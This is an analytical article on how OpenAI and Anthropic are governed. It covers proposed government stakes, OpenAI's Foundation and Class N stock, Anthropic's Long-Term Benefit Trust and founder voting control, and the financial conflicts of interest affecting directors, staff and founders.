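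Public stakes in AI developers are still proposals. Altman first suggested one to the administration in 2025, according to Quartz. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would let people "directly share in the upside", as quoted by the think tank American Action Forum. The company might donate shares to start the fund, and the 5% stakes Altman later proposed would go into a similar one.

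Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more. In June he announced a bill that would make AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock (Fortune, 2026). The government would also get votes on their boards, according to Traders Union's *U.S. AI stake proposal gains cross-party backing as labs approach flotations*. Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50% (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

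Trump liked the general idea, describing it in Axios' *Trump* (2026) as "a partnership with the American public". More recently, when an interviewer asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about such a stake. Trump has also rejected calls to slow AI development, but he did so before the government owned any part of these companies, so financial dependence can't explain his position.

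Even a large public fund would pay each citizen little. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% of six leading companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and the rest grew by 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade and then have nothing left. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which spends only its returns. An $800 billion fund that paid out 4% a year would provide $32 billion, a little under $100 for each American.

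### Whether a stake adds to the conflict

The US government already benefits when companies do well, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Owning 5% of a developer's shares would still change its incentives, because tax revenue depends less on which company succeeds. If a regulator delays one developer's model and customers move to an American rival, the government loses tax from the first company but collects more from the second. Its shares in the first company would still fall in value.

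A government with shares in only one developer would therefore have a reason to favour it. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove that reason, but the government could still gain by protecting them from newcomers or from rules that slowed the whole industry. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted concern that a stake could cause regulatory conflicts.

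The size of the stake matters too. Suppose that releasing a model now rather than in six months would add $60 billion to a developer's value, mostly by taking customers from rivals, and would cause $20 billion of expected harm to the public. A government with a 5% stake would gain $3 billion, so if it counted all the harm, it would still prefer to wait. With a 50% stake it would gain $30 billion and might allow the release. A government that ignored part of the harm, perhaps because it would occur abroad or after the next election, might allow the release with a smaller stake.

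Supporters of public ownership can answer that a large shareholder has influence as well as an interest in profits. A government with seats on the board could see the accounts and safety reports, and it could vote to delay a release without passing a law. The League of Nations might have learned much sooner what was happening on Nauru if it could have appointed one of the phosphate commissioners. A government also has to deal with the consequences of an AI disaster, so it has more reason than most shareholders to want caution.

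This argument works only if the shares come with real power. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The 5% stakes Altman proposed would presumably give it little control, while the board votes in Sanders's plan would give it a lot. More control would not necessarily lead to more caution. A government that wanted to beat China could use its votes to speed a developer up, and any directors it appointed would normally owe duties to the company rather than to the public.

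### Weakening the dependence

Fixed payments would remove most of a recipient's incentive to protect a developer's profits. Suppose a developer pays a public fund $5 billion a year, whatever it earns. If a regulator delays a model, the fund loses nothing as long as the developer stays in business. The states' support for Philip Morris shows that this exception can matter, but a fund that only needs a developer to survive has less to lose from a delay than one that needs it to grow. However, the public would not share in a windfall. Tying payments more closely to profits would share more of the wealth, but it would also increase what the recipient loses by restraining the company.

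A separate fund could hold the shares, run by managers whom the regulator does not appoint and who have no say over AI policy. If the money went straight to citizens, the government's budget would not depend on it. But citizens vote, and they can become attached to a payment. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. When the governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016 to help close a budget gap, many Alaskans were furious, and the winner of the next election for governor had promised to restore it in full.

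The fund could also sell its AI shares gradually and buy a wide range of other investments. Norway's oil fund invests only outside Norway, so its returns don't depend much on how the government treats companies at home. Reducing an AI fund's dependence on AI companies would be harder because they now make up a large part of the world's stock markets. The fund would also miss some of the gain if a developer became enormously valuable after the fund had sold its shares.

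A windfall clause could adopt part of each remedy. It could base payments on the developer's average profits over ten years, for example, so that a six-month delay would hardly change what recipients received. It could also keep payments at their previous level whenever a regulator ordered a pause, but the developer would then bear the cost of the pause and have one more reason to oppose it.

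## Control separated from profit at OpenAI and Anthropic

Averaging payments over ten years would weaken a recipient's interest in a developer's next release but not remove it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to separate control from profit more directly. Their investors can profit without limit, but a body barred from distributing profits to its members chooses all or most of the directors.

If a director owns $50 million of a developer's shares, and delaying a model for six months would cut the share price by 4%, voting for the delay would cost her $2 million. A director without shares would not face that loss and could concentrate on the safety evidence. The developer can still sell stock to pay for computers, because its investors give up votes rather than profits.

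But a director without shares also loses nothing from a bad decision. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the board could do as it liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever". He had assumed nobody would copy the arrangement. Unilever eventually got around the board by selling the Israeli business to a local company.

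### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to weigh shareholders' interests, the company's stated public benefit, and the interests of other people the company materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

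The law does not specify how much weight directors should give each interest. They meet their duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. This standard is so easy to meet that a court would probably accept a board's decision to release a model early to please investors, or a decision to hold the same model back for a year of tests. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict here, so the director with $50 million of stock could take part in either decision.

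Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, a 2% holding would have cost about $19 billion. At the $83 price of its public offering, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The listing therefore made it much easier to sue, including for shareholders who think the board cares too little about profit.

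People who own no shares cannot sue under this law, even if a model badly harms them, because the company's public benefit purpose gives its directors no duty to them. They could still bring an ordinary claim for their injuries. The law allows the board to be cautious but doesn't require it to be, so it matters a great deal who chooses the directors.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

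Under the October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The memorandum does not describe the removal power as "sole", so other shareholders may have some say in removing a director, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

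The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N stock. It needs approval to create any other stock that votes on directors, except Class B shares. Without that rule, the company could give investors a new class of stock with a billion votes.

The Foundation appoints directors through its Class N shares, which are separate from its ordinary shares. Issuing new shares can dilute its 26% stake but not this power. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares, invest the proceeds in government bonds and still choose the whole board.

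Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, treats this as a risk investors should know about before OpenAI lists its shares. Bracy and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI disclosed such risks. They point out that the Foundation must put its mission above the share price, and would still have to even if it no longer owned any shares.

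A sale might improve safety. The Foundation would have money for its charitable work and much less to gain from a fast release, though its warrant would still reward a very large rise in the share price. But it would also give up most of what it could gain if the company became enormously successful, which is a serious loss if the aim is to share the wealth.

The Foundation can give up control too. Under the memorandum, its own board decides whether to relinquish its Class N stock. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its right to appoint directors. This requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, though he has reserved his legal rights. The directors would have to explain how losing control served the mission, and they could not give control away for nothing, because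 control of a company this large is a valuable charitable asset. But a buyer might offer a fair price, which would leave the Foundation with more money and no say over the models.

### The safety rule and the power to halt a release

On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. Suppose a test finds a safety problem in a model that is ready to launch, and a month's delay would cost $2 billion in sales. OpenAI's board may not weigh that loss, though an ordinary public benefit corporation's board could.

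The rule is strict, but its boundaries are unclear. Bracy notes that the company's articles do not define "safety and security". A launch date is a safety matter if the model might help someone make a weapon, but a decision about how to divide engineers between product work and testing is harder to classify. The directors could also treat a large computing contract as ordinary business and consider shareholders' interests when they sign it. The company would then need revenue to pay for the contract, and delaying a launch later could threaten its survival.

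A director who considers only the mission can also reach the conclusion investors want. She might argue that OpenAI has to keep up with its rivals to have any influence over how AI develops, and therefore has to launch now.

A Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, and the Foundation and the company must sign a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. When the arrangement began, most directors sat on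 both the Foundation's board and the company's.

The public does not know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that the company can stop work on its best models, but the committee may have had nothing to do with it. If the committee never announces its decisions, outsiders can't tell whether it negotiates hard in private or approves everything.

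### What happened when a board used its power

OpenAI's nonprofit directors controlled the for-profit business and, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explained, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023, they fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Many of the employees held equity in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion and would have lost most of that value if everyone had left. Money may not have been their only motive, since they may also have liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly.

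The episode is not a clean test of a safety veto, because accounts conflict on whether safety motivated the firing. Fortune reports that safety was part of the reason. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that what happened in the boardroom remains contested, though an independent review found a breakdown in trust. OpenAI's summary of that review said the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety.

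Still, the directors had every legal power they needed to choose the chief executive, but they lost because they could not make researchers work for the one they chose. Class N stock does not change that. The safety committee may have an easier time because delaying one model is a much smaller imposition on staff than replacing their boss. But if the delay lasted long enough to put the value of their shares at risk, staff could threaten to leave again.

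### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI but chose a different structure. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of Anthropic stock called Class T. The stock pays nothing and normally carries a vote only on certain directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trust would elect a growing number of directors. The trust can now elect and remove four of the seven.

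Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither the founders nor the investors formally choose them. A trustee can be paid and still be financially disinterested, because a fixed fee would give her no share in Anthropic's profits, though a generous fee might make her reluctant to upset whoever sets it.

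When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust, Anthropic described it as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a company spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The trust would have to act indirectly, by persuading the directors it had elected or replacing them with people who agreed with it.

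Those directors do not work for the trust. They have the same duties as the rest of Anthropic's board, including the duty to consider shareholders' financial interests, and no rule requires them to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. If a month's delay would cost Anthropic $2 billion, they can take that loss into account. They may still want to please the people who chose them, and TheWrap expected that they would have to balance the two.

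After Altman's return to OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Hadfield seems closer to the truth. A board with four trust-elected directors could vote to dismiss the chief executive, and the staff would have the same reasons to object as OpenAI's did. Having the trust act through directors makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it would also slow the trust down in an emergency.

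The trust's only known uses of its power are appointments to Anthropic's board. In May 2025 it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Another appointment in April 2026 gave its appointees a majority on the board for the first time, according to Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026).

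That majority lasted until May, when one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust lacked a majority, and the executive it was most likely to need to overrule had the casting vote. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

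The same certificate required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask its directors to step in. But Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might have limited whom the trust could appoint, and the post called on it to release both.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its choice of directors partly supports this view. Besides Hastings, they are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. All three have run or overseen large organisations, and none has a background in AI safety research, though Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies must prove their products are safe before selling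 them. In October Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee.

### Seven founders and one share

Anthropic's stock market listing gave its founders a power that the original trust arrangement did not include. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders, holds one share of Class F stock. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

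Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how the LLC votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who each own about 2% of Anthropic can therefore outvote all the other shareholders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders' voting power does not depend on their economic stake and does not shrink when the company issues more shares.

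Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. The amendment kept the founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority on the board. Anthropic and its selling stockholders then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, up from the 825 million shares first planned (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers paid $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), for Class A shares that cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. Large business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but almost no votes. At OpenAI, by contrast, Class N is the stock that controls the company.

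The founders can also vote shares they don't own. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. A founder who gives stock to charity may thus keep influence over the company after giving up the money.

Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They built the company together and have stayed together for more than five years. Their votes also make a hostile takeover very hard, which is an advantage if the likely buyer cares less about safety. Spreading the power among seven people is safer than giving it to one.

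Founder control is common in technology companies, including Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times. A family trust there holds most of a class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors, partly to protect the paper's independence, and the family also owns a valuable stake in the business. Anthropic splits these roles between its trust, which has no stake, and its founders, whose stakes are worth about $20 billion each at the offering price.

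By default, a Delaware company needs approval from both its board and a majority of its shareholders' votes to merge with another company or to stop being a public benefit corporation. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could block such a proposal on the board and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote, so neither group could sell the company to a careless buyer alone. This protection disappears if both groups agree to a sale, or if the founders can overrule the trust.

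### Overriding the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe and described the trust as an experiment. Shareholders could use this power to stop foolish or corrupt trustees, but they could also use it against trustees who were right about a danger and whose decisions would be expensive to follow.

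The shareholder vote required to override the trust has changed over time. According to a Longterm Wiki entry based on a machine check of an older certificate, one way of doing so required 85% of the voting power. By October 2026, on loops's reading, the certificate no longer let shareholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust after the listing. Anthropic employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which pays nothing and carries votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) earlier described this stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

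This makes the override unusually hard for outside investors to use. A pension fund or a rival company could buy billions of dollars of Class A stock and still be unable to remove the trust. But the founders and most long-serving employees also own a lot of ordinary stock, so the people who can overrule the disinterested trustees have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 before they could defeat the board. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on some matters, which could settle a dispute more calmly but might also make the trustees give in sooner.

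Business Standard reported that the founders' power would last as long as at least three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares, which may be a long time. If only three founders remained and each still had one vote, two of them could direct 50.1% of the company's votes. The power would therefore become more concentrated as founders left, and would end once fewer than three held enough shares.

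Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders would have much more influence over the seats that the trust does not fill. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors at a time, which would slow a takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage. Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the Class T stock. But those provisions give directors so much discretion that the new owner could probably appoint people who would do what it wanted.

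### Comparing the two arrangements

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not profit from control | The Foundation's directors, who must use its gains for charity | The trust and its trustees |
| Who still profits | Investors, staff and the Foundation as an institution | Investors, staff and the founders |
| What is shielded from shareholders | The choice of directors, and all safety and security decisions | The choice of four of the seven directors |
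| Who can undo the arrangement | The Foundation's board | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's rules are stronger on paper. Its directors are not allowed to consider profit in safety decisions, a committee can halt a release, and no group of investors or employees can vote to abolish the Foundation's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the structure "requires primacy for safety and security". OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, has argued that it keeps the nonprofit in control while giving it large resources before AGI arrives. Those resources are also the structure's weakness, because the Foundation becomes much richer if the company does well.

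Anthropic's trust is more clearly separated from profit, since the trust's own finances don't depend on the company's value. But it has less control. It has no published power to stop a particular model, and people with billions of dollars at stake can apparently overrule it. Anthropic's arrangement relies more on its founders' character than OpenAI's does. This may work well while the founders agree with the trust, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the trust was influencing them or leaving them alone.

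The trust is meant to keep Anthropic's board independent, but its control has also made it easier for an executive to help oversee the board's membership. Because one body, the trust, elects most of the directors, the Nasdaq stock exchange classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard, Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

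Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances, including delaying or abandoning opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. Such a warning also protects the company if investors later complain, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic will make such decisions. Dario Amodei made a stronger commitment on the day the company's shares began trading. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz reads the filing as more guarded than Amodei's message. He thinks that it plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and that the company will not slow down much unless its rivals do too.

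Some of the pressure may come from investors who hardly vote. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Google did, and Anthropic then held back a model for six months, it might miss a target and lose money it needed for computing, even if the trust, the founders and the whole board agreed that the delay was right.

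## Directors, founders and trustees with money at stake

Google's revenue targets would put pressure on Anthropic as a company. The people who run a developer can also have interests of their own, such as a seat on a second board, a stake in a supplier, shares in the developer, or a charity that depends on those shares.

### Nine people on two boards

The OpenAI Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the board of the company it controls. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021. *OpenAI Report Card*, a 2026 assessment by critics of the company, calls this overlap a structural conflict of interest. The Foundation's announcements fit the critics' count. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and the Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin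 Vince were joining OpenAI's "boards", in the plural.

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. OpenAI's agreement with California had given the Foundation a year to add a director who was not on the company's board, and the Foundation met that deadline about six weeks early. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

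The Foundation's main power is to choose and remove the company's directors, so most of its board would be voting on their own seats. The overlap also matters when the two organisations' financial interests differ. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and sells $50 billion of new shares to a business partner at 10% below their fair value. A foundation with a 25% stake would lose about $1.3 billion. It ought to object, but most of its board would already have approved the sale as company directors.

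There is a reasonable case for some overlap between the two boards. Parent organisations often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board, and this helps the Foundation find out what the company is doing. Directors who also owe duties to a charity may take the mission more seriously than directors chosen by investors would. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works because the boards deliberate in private.

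Kolter and Christiano can't outvote the other nine, but they could form a committee to negotiate with the company on the Foundation's behalf. Under Delaware's rules for companies, a committee needs at least two members for its approval to help protect a deal from legal challenges over conflicts of interest.

Some critics doubt that a safety researcher can stay independent after joining OpenAI in any role. A commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that affiliation with the company had led safety researchers, including the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". This is one person's opinion, but no rule on shareholdings would address the worry, because it isn't about money.

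### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Sam Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) put their total value at more than $2 billion. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, so a rule against owning the developer's shares would have cost him nothing. He could still have profited from OpenAI's choice of suppliers and partners.

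| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Signed an agreement in 2024 on future energy supplies |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Processes payments for ChatGPT |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Worked with OpenAI on an AI model for biology |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | Sells computing to OpenAI under a contract worth at least $10 billion |
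| Reddit (online forums) | None, because he had sold his shares | Licensed its content to OpenAI in 2024 |

Helion is the most serious case. Altman first invested in it in 2015 and added $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The House Oversight Committee is investigating conflicts of interest at nonprofits, and its letter to Altman (2026) cites press reports that he also proposed a much larger deal. Under that deal, OpenAI would have invested roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. If Altman's percentage had stayed the same, his stake would have risen from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion. The gain would have been only on paper, since Helion has no revenue and he might not have found buyers at that price.

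The Cerebras contract is far larger, but Altman had much less to gain from it. If the deal had tripled the value of his $3.2 million stake, he would have made $6.4 million. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a director, Adam D'Angelo, also own Cerebras shares. It puts the contract at $20 billion and Reuters puts it at $10 billion, possibly because OpenAI and Cerebras expanded the deal.

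OpenAI gained from Cerebras too. Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that Cerebras's stock market listing would give OpenAI a windfall that could eventually exceed $5 billion. A deal can thus benefit both the developer and its insiders. The developer's gain would be no defence under the strict English rule on unauthorised gains, but in Delaware it would help to show that the deal was fair.

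The House committee asked OpenAI for a briefing and for its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. It also noted that Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman might be less inclined to question a deal that enriched them both.

Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to examine OpenAI's documents before the company lists its shares. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times quotes their claim that Altman "has a history of self-dealing". Politics may have played a part. Musk owns a rival developer, and the committee's chairman had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration. But the figures for Altman's holdings come from a court document, so they don't depend on his critics' motives.

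OpenAI replied that Altman had disclosed his interests and stayed out of the decisions. Altman testified that he was recused "on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the companies explored a larger deal. Taylor testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his investments.

Musk's lawyer pressed Altman hardest on Reddit, asking about his role in negotiating a $200 million data deal while he held a significant stake in the company, according to GeekWire. Altman answered that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms, which he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". But someone who has recused himself would not normally take part in the negotiations.

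Taylor's testimony is some evidence that the board knew about Altman's investments. But he is not an ideal witness, because he runs Sierra, a software company that *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an OpenAI partner. The public learned the size of Altman's stakes only because Musk sued.

### Staff shares and the dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI had taken some care to keep its directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had no stake in the company, but its employees did, and many were about to sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of those shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

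Suppose an engineer had $4 million of equity and planned to sell a quarter of it. Before Altman's dismissal, she could expect $1 million in cash within a few months. If her colleagues left for Microsoft, she might get nothing from the sale, and her other $3 million of equity could become worthless. She had a strong reason to sign the staff letter threatening to quit, whatever she thought of Altman. Microsoft had also said publicly that it would match the pay of anyone who joined, so she could make the threat without risking her salary.

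Money was not the only reason people signed the letter. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed and said he regretted his part in the decision. But if the planned sale influenced even a third of the staff, the board would have had trouble running the company without them. The sale went ahead in early 2024, after Altman's return.

The dispute was partly about Altman's own finances. According to the Wall Street Journal report, perceived conflicts of interest contributed to his removal. The House committee's letter quotes an earlier article on how little the directors knew about his investments. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund, and the company transferred control of it to someone else in 2024.

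OpenAI employees have much more money at stake now. In October 2025 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, and by May 2026 private investors valued the company at around $850 billion.

### Charities that depend on the share price

The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health research and on making society more resilient to AI. Almost all its wealth is OpenAI stock, worth close to $200 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost it about $20 billion. A government that relies on a developer's profits has a similar problem, but the Foundation also chooses the developer's board.

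The Foundation's directors can't keep this money, so the conflict is milder than one over their own shares, but in one way the temptation is harder to resist. A director who would never take a bribe might sincerely believe that $20 billion of medical research would save more lives than another two months of testing. She might be right, but she would be comparing research she can plan and count with a danger nobody knows how to measure.

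Anthropic set up its own charitable fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At Anthropic's public offering price of $83 a share, the first 5% was worth about $70 billion.

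The extra shares make the fund's value unusually sensitive to the company's growth. If the company's value rises by half, from a baseline of $1.4 trillion to $2.1 trillion, and the board adds the 2%, the fund's holding more than doubles, from $70 billion to $147 billion.

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund does not choose any of the developer's directors, so its dependence on the share price can't influence a release in the same way. But it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it offers the public a share of the gains without giving anyone outside Anthropic a say in how to spend them. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

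Large donations of stock can create conflicts of interest for people who own no shares. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, the fund, the founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' gifts would together put roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares towards public purposes. Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust may not have a financial interest in the company, but a trustee could run a charity that hopes for some of this money. The trust's chair, Buddy Shah, works in global health, where a few billion dollars would make a large difference. There is no sign that the prospect of donations has affected the trust's decisions, but a rule that covers only trustees' own finances would not address such a conflict.

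### Anthropic's founders after the listing

Anthropic's seven founders each held about 240 million shares before the company listed in November 2026, according to calculations from the filing in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million before costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B as Stock Plunge Leaves Investors Facing Brutally Dismal*. That was less than 2% of each founder's holding. The rest was worth about $20 billion per founder, and the founders' special share still gives them 50.1% of the general vote.

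The founders' wealth now changes daily with the share price. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and at $82.79 on 25 November, so each founder lost about $3.4 billion on paper in less than a week. If delaying a model cut the price by 4%, each would lose roughly $800 million.

The timing of a delay could also matter to them. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that agreements signed before the listing let the founders sell up to 29% of their holdings after a coming earnings report. For each founder, that is more than $5 billion of stock. Anyone planning to sell then would have a reason not to announce a safety problem the week before. Tangermann concedes that nobody can tell why the founders sold in November, and people who have promised to give away most of their wealth may need to sell some of it.

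All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the last private share price, $58.90. A month later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put it at $112 billion, almost entirely because the share price in the offering was $83. Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, so a founder who changed their mind could keep the money.

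If the founders keep their word, the pledge will reduce the conflict considerably. A founder who intends to keep 20% of $20 billion has $4 billion of personal wealth at stake. The 4% fall would then cost her $160 million and the causes she supports $640 million. She might mind the loss to those causes more than her own.

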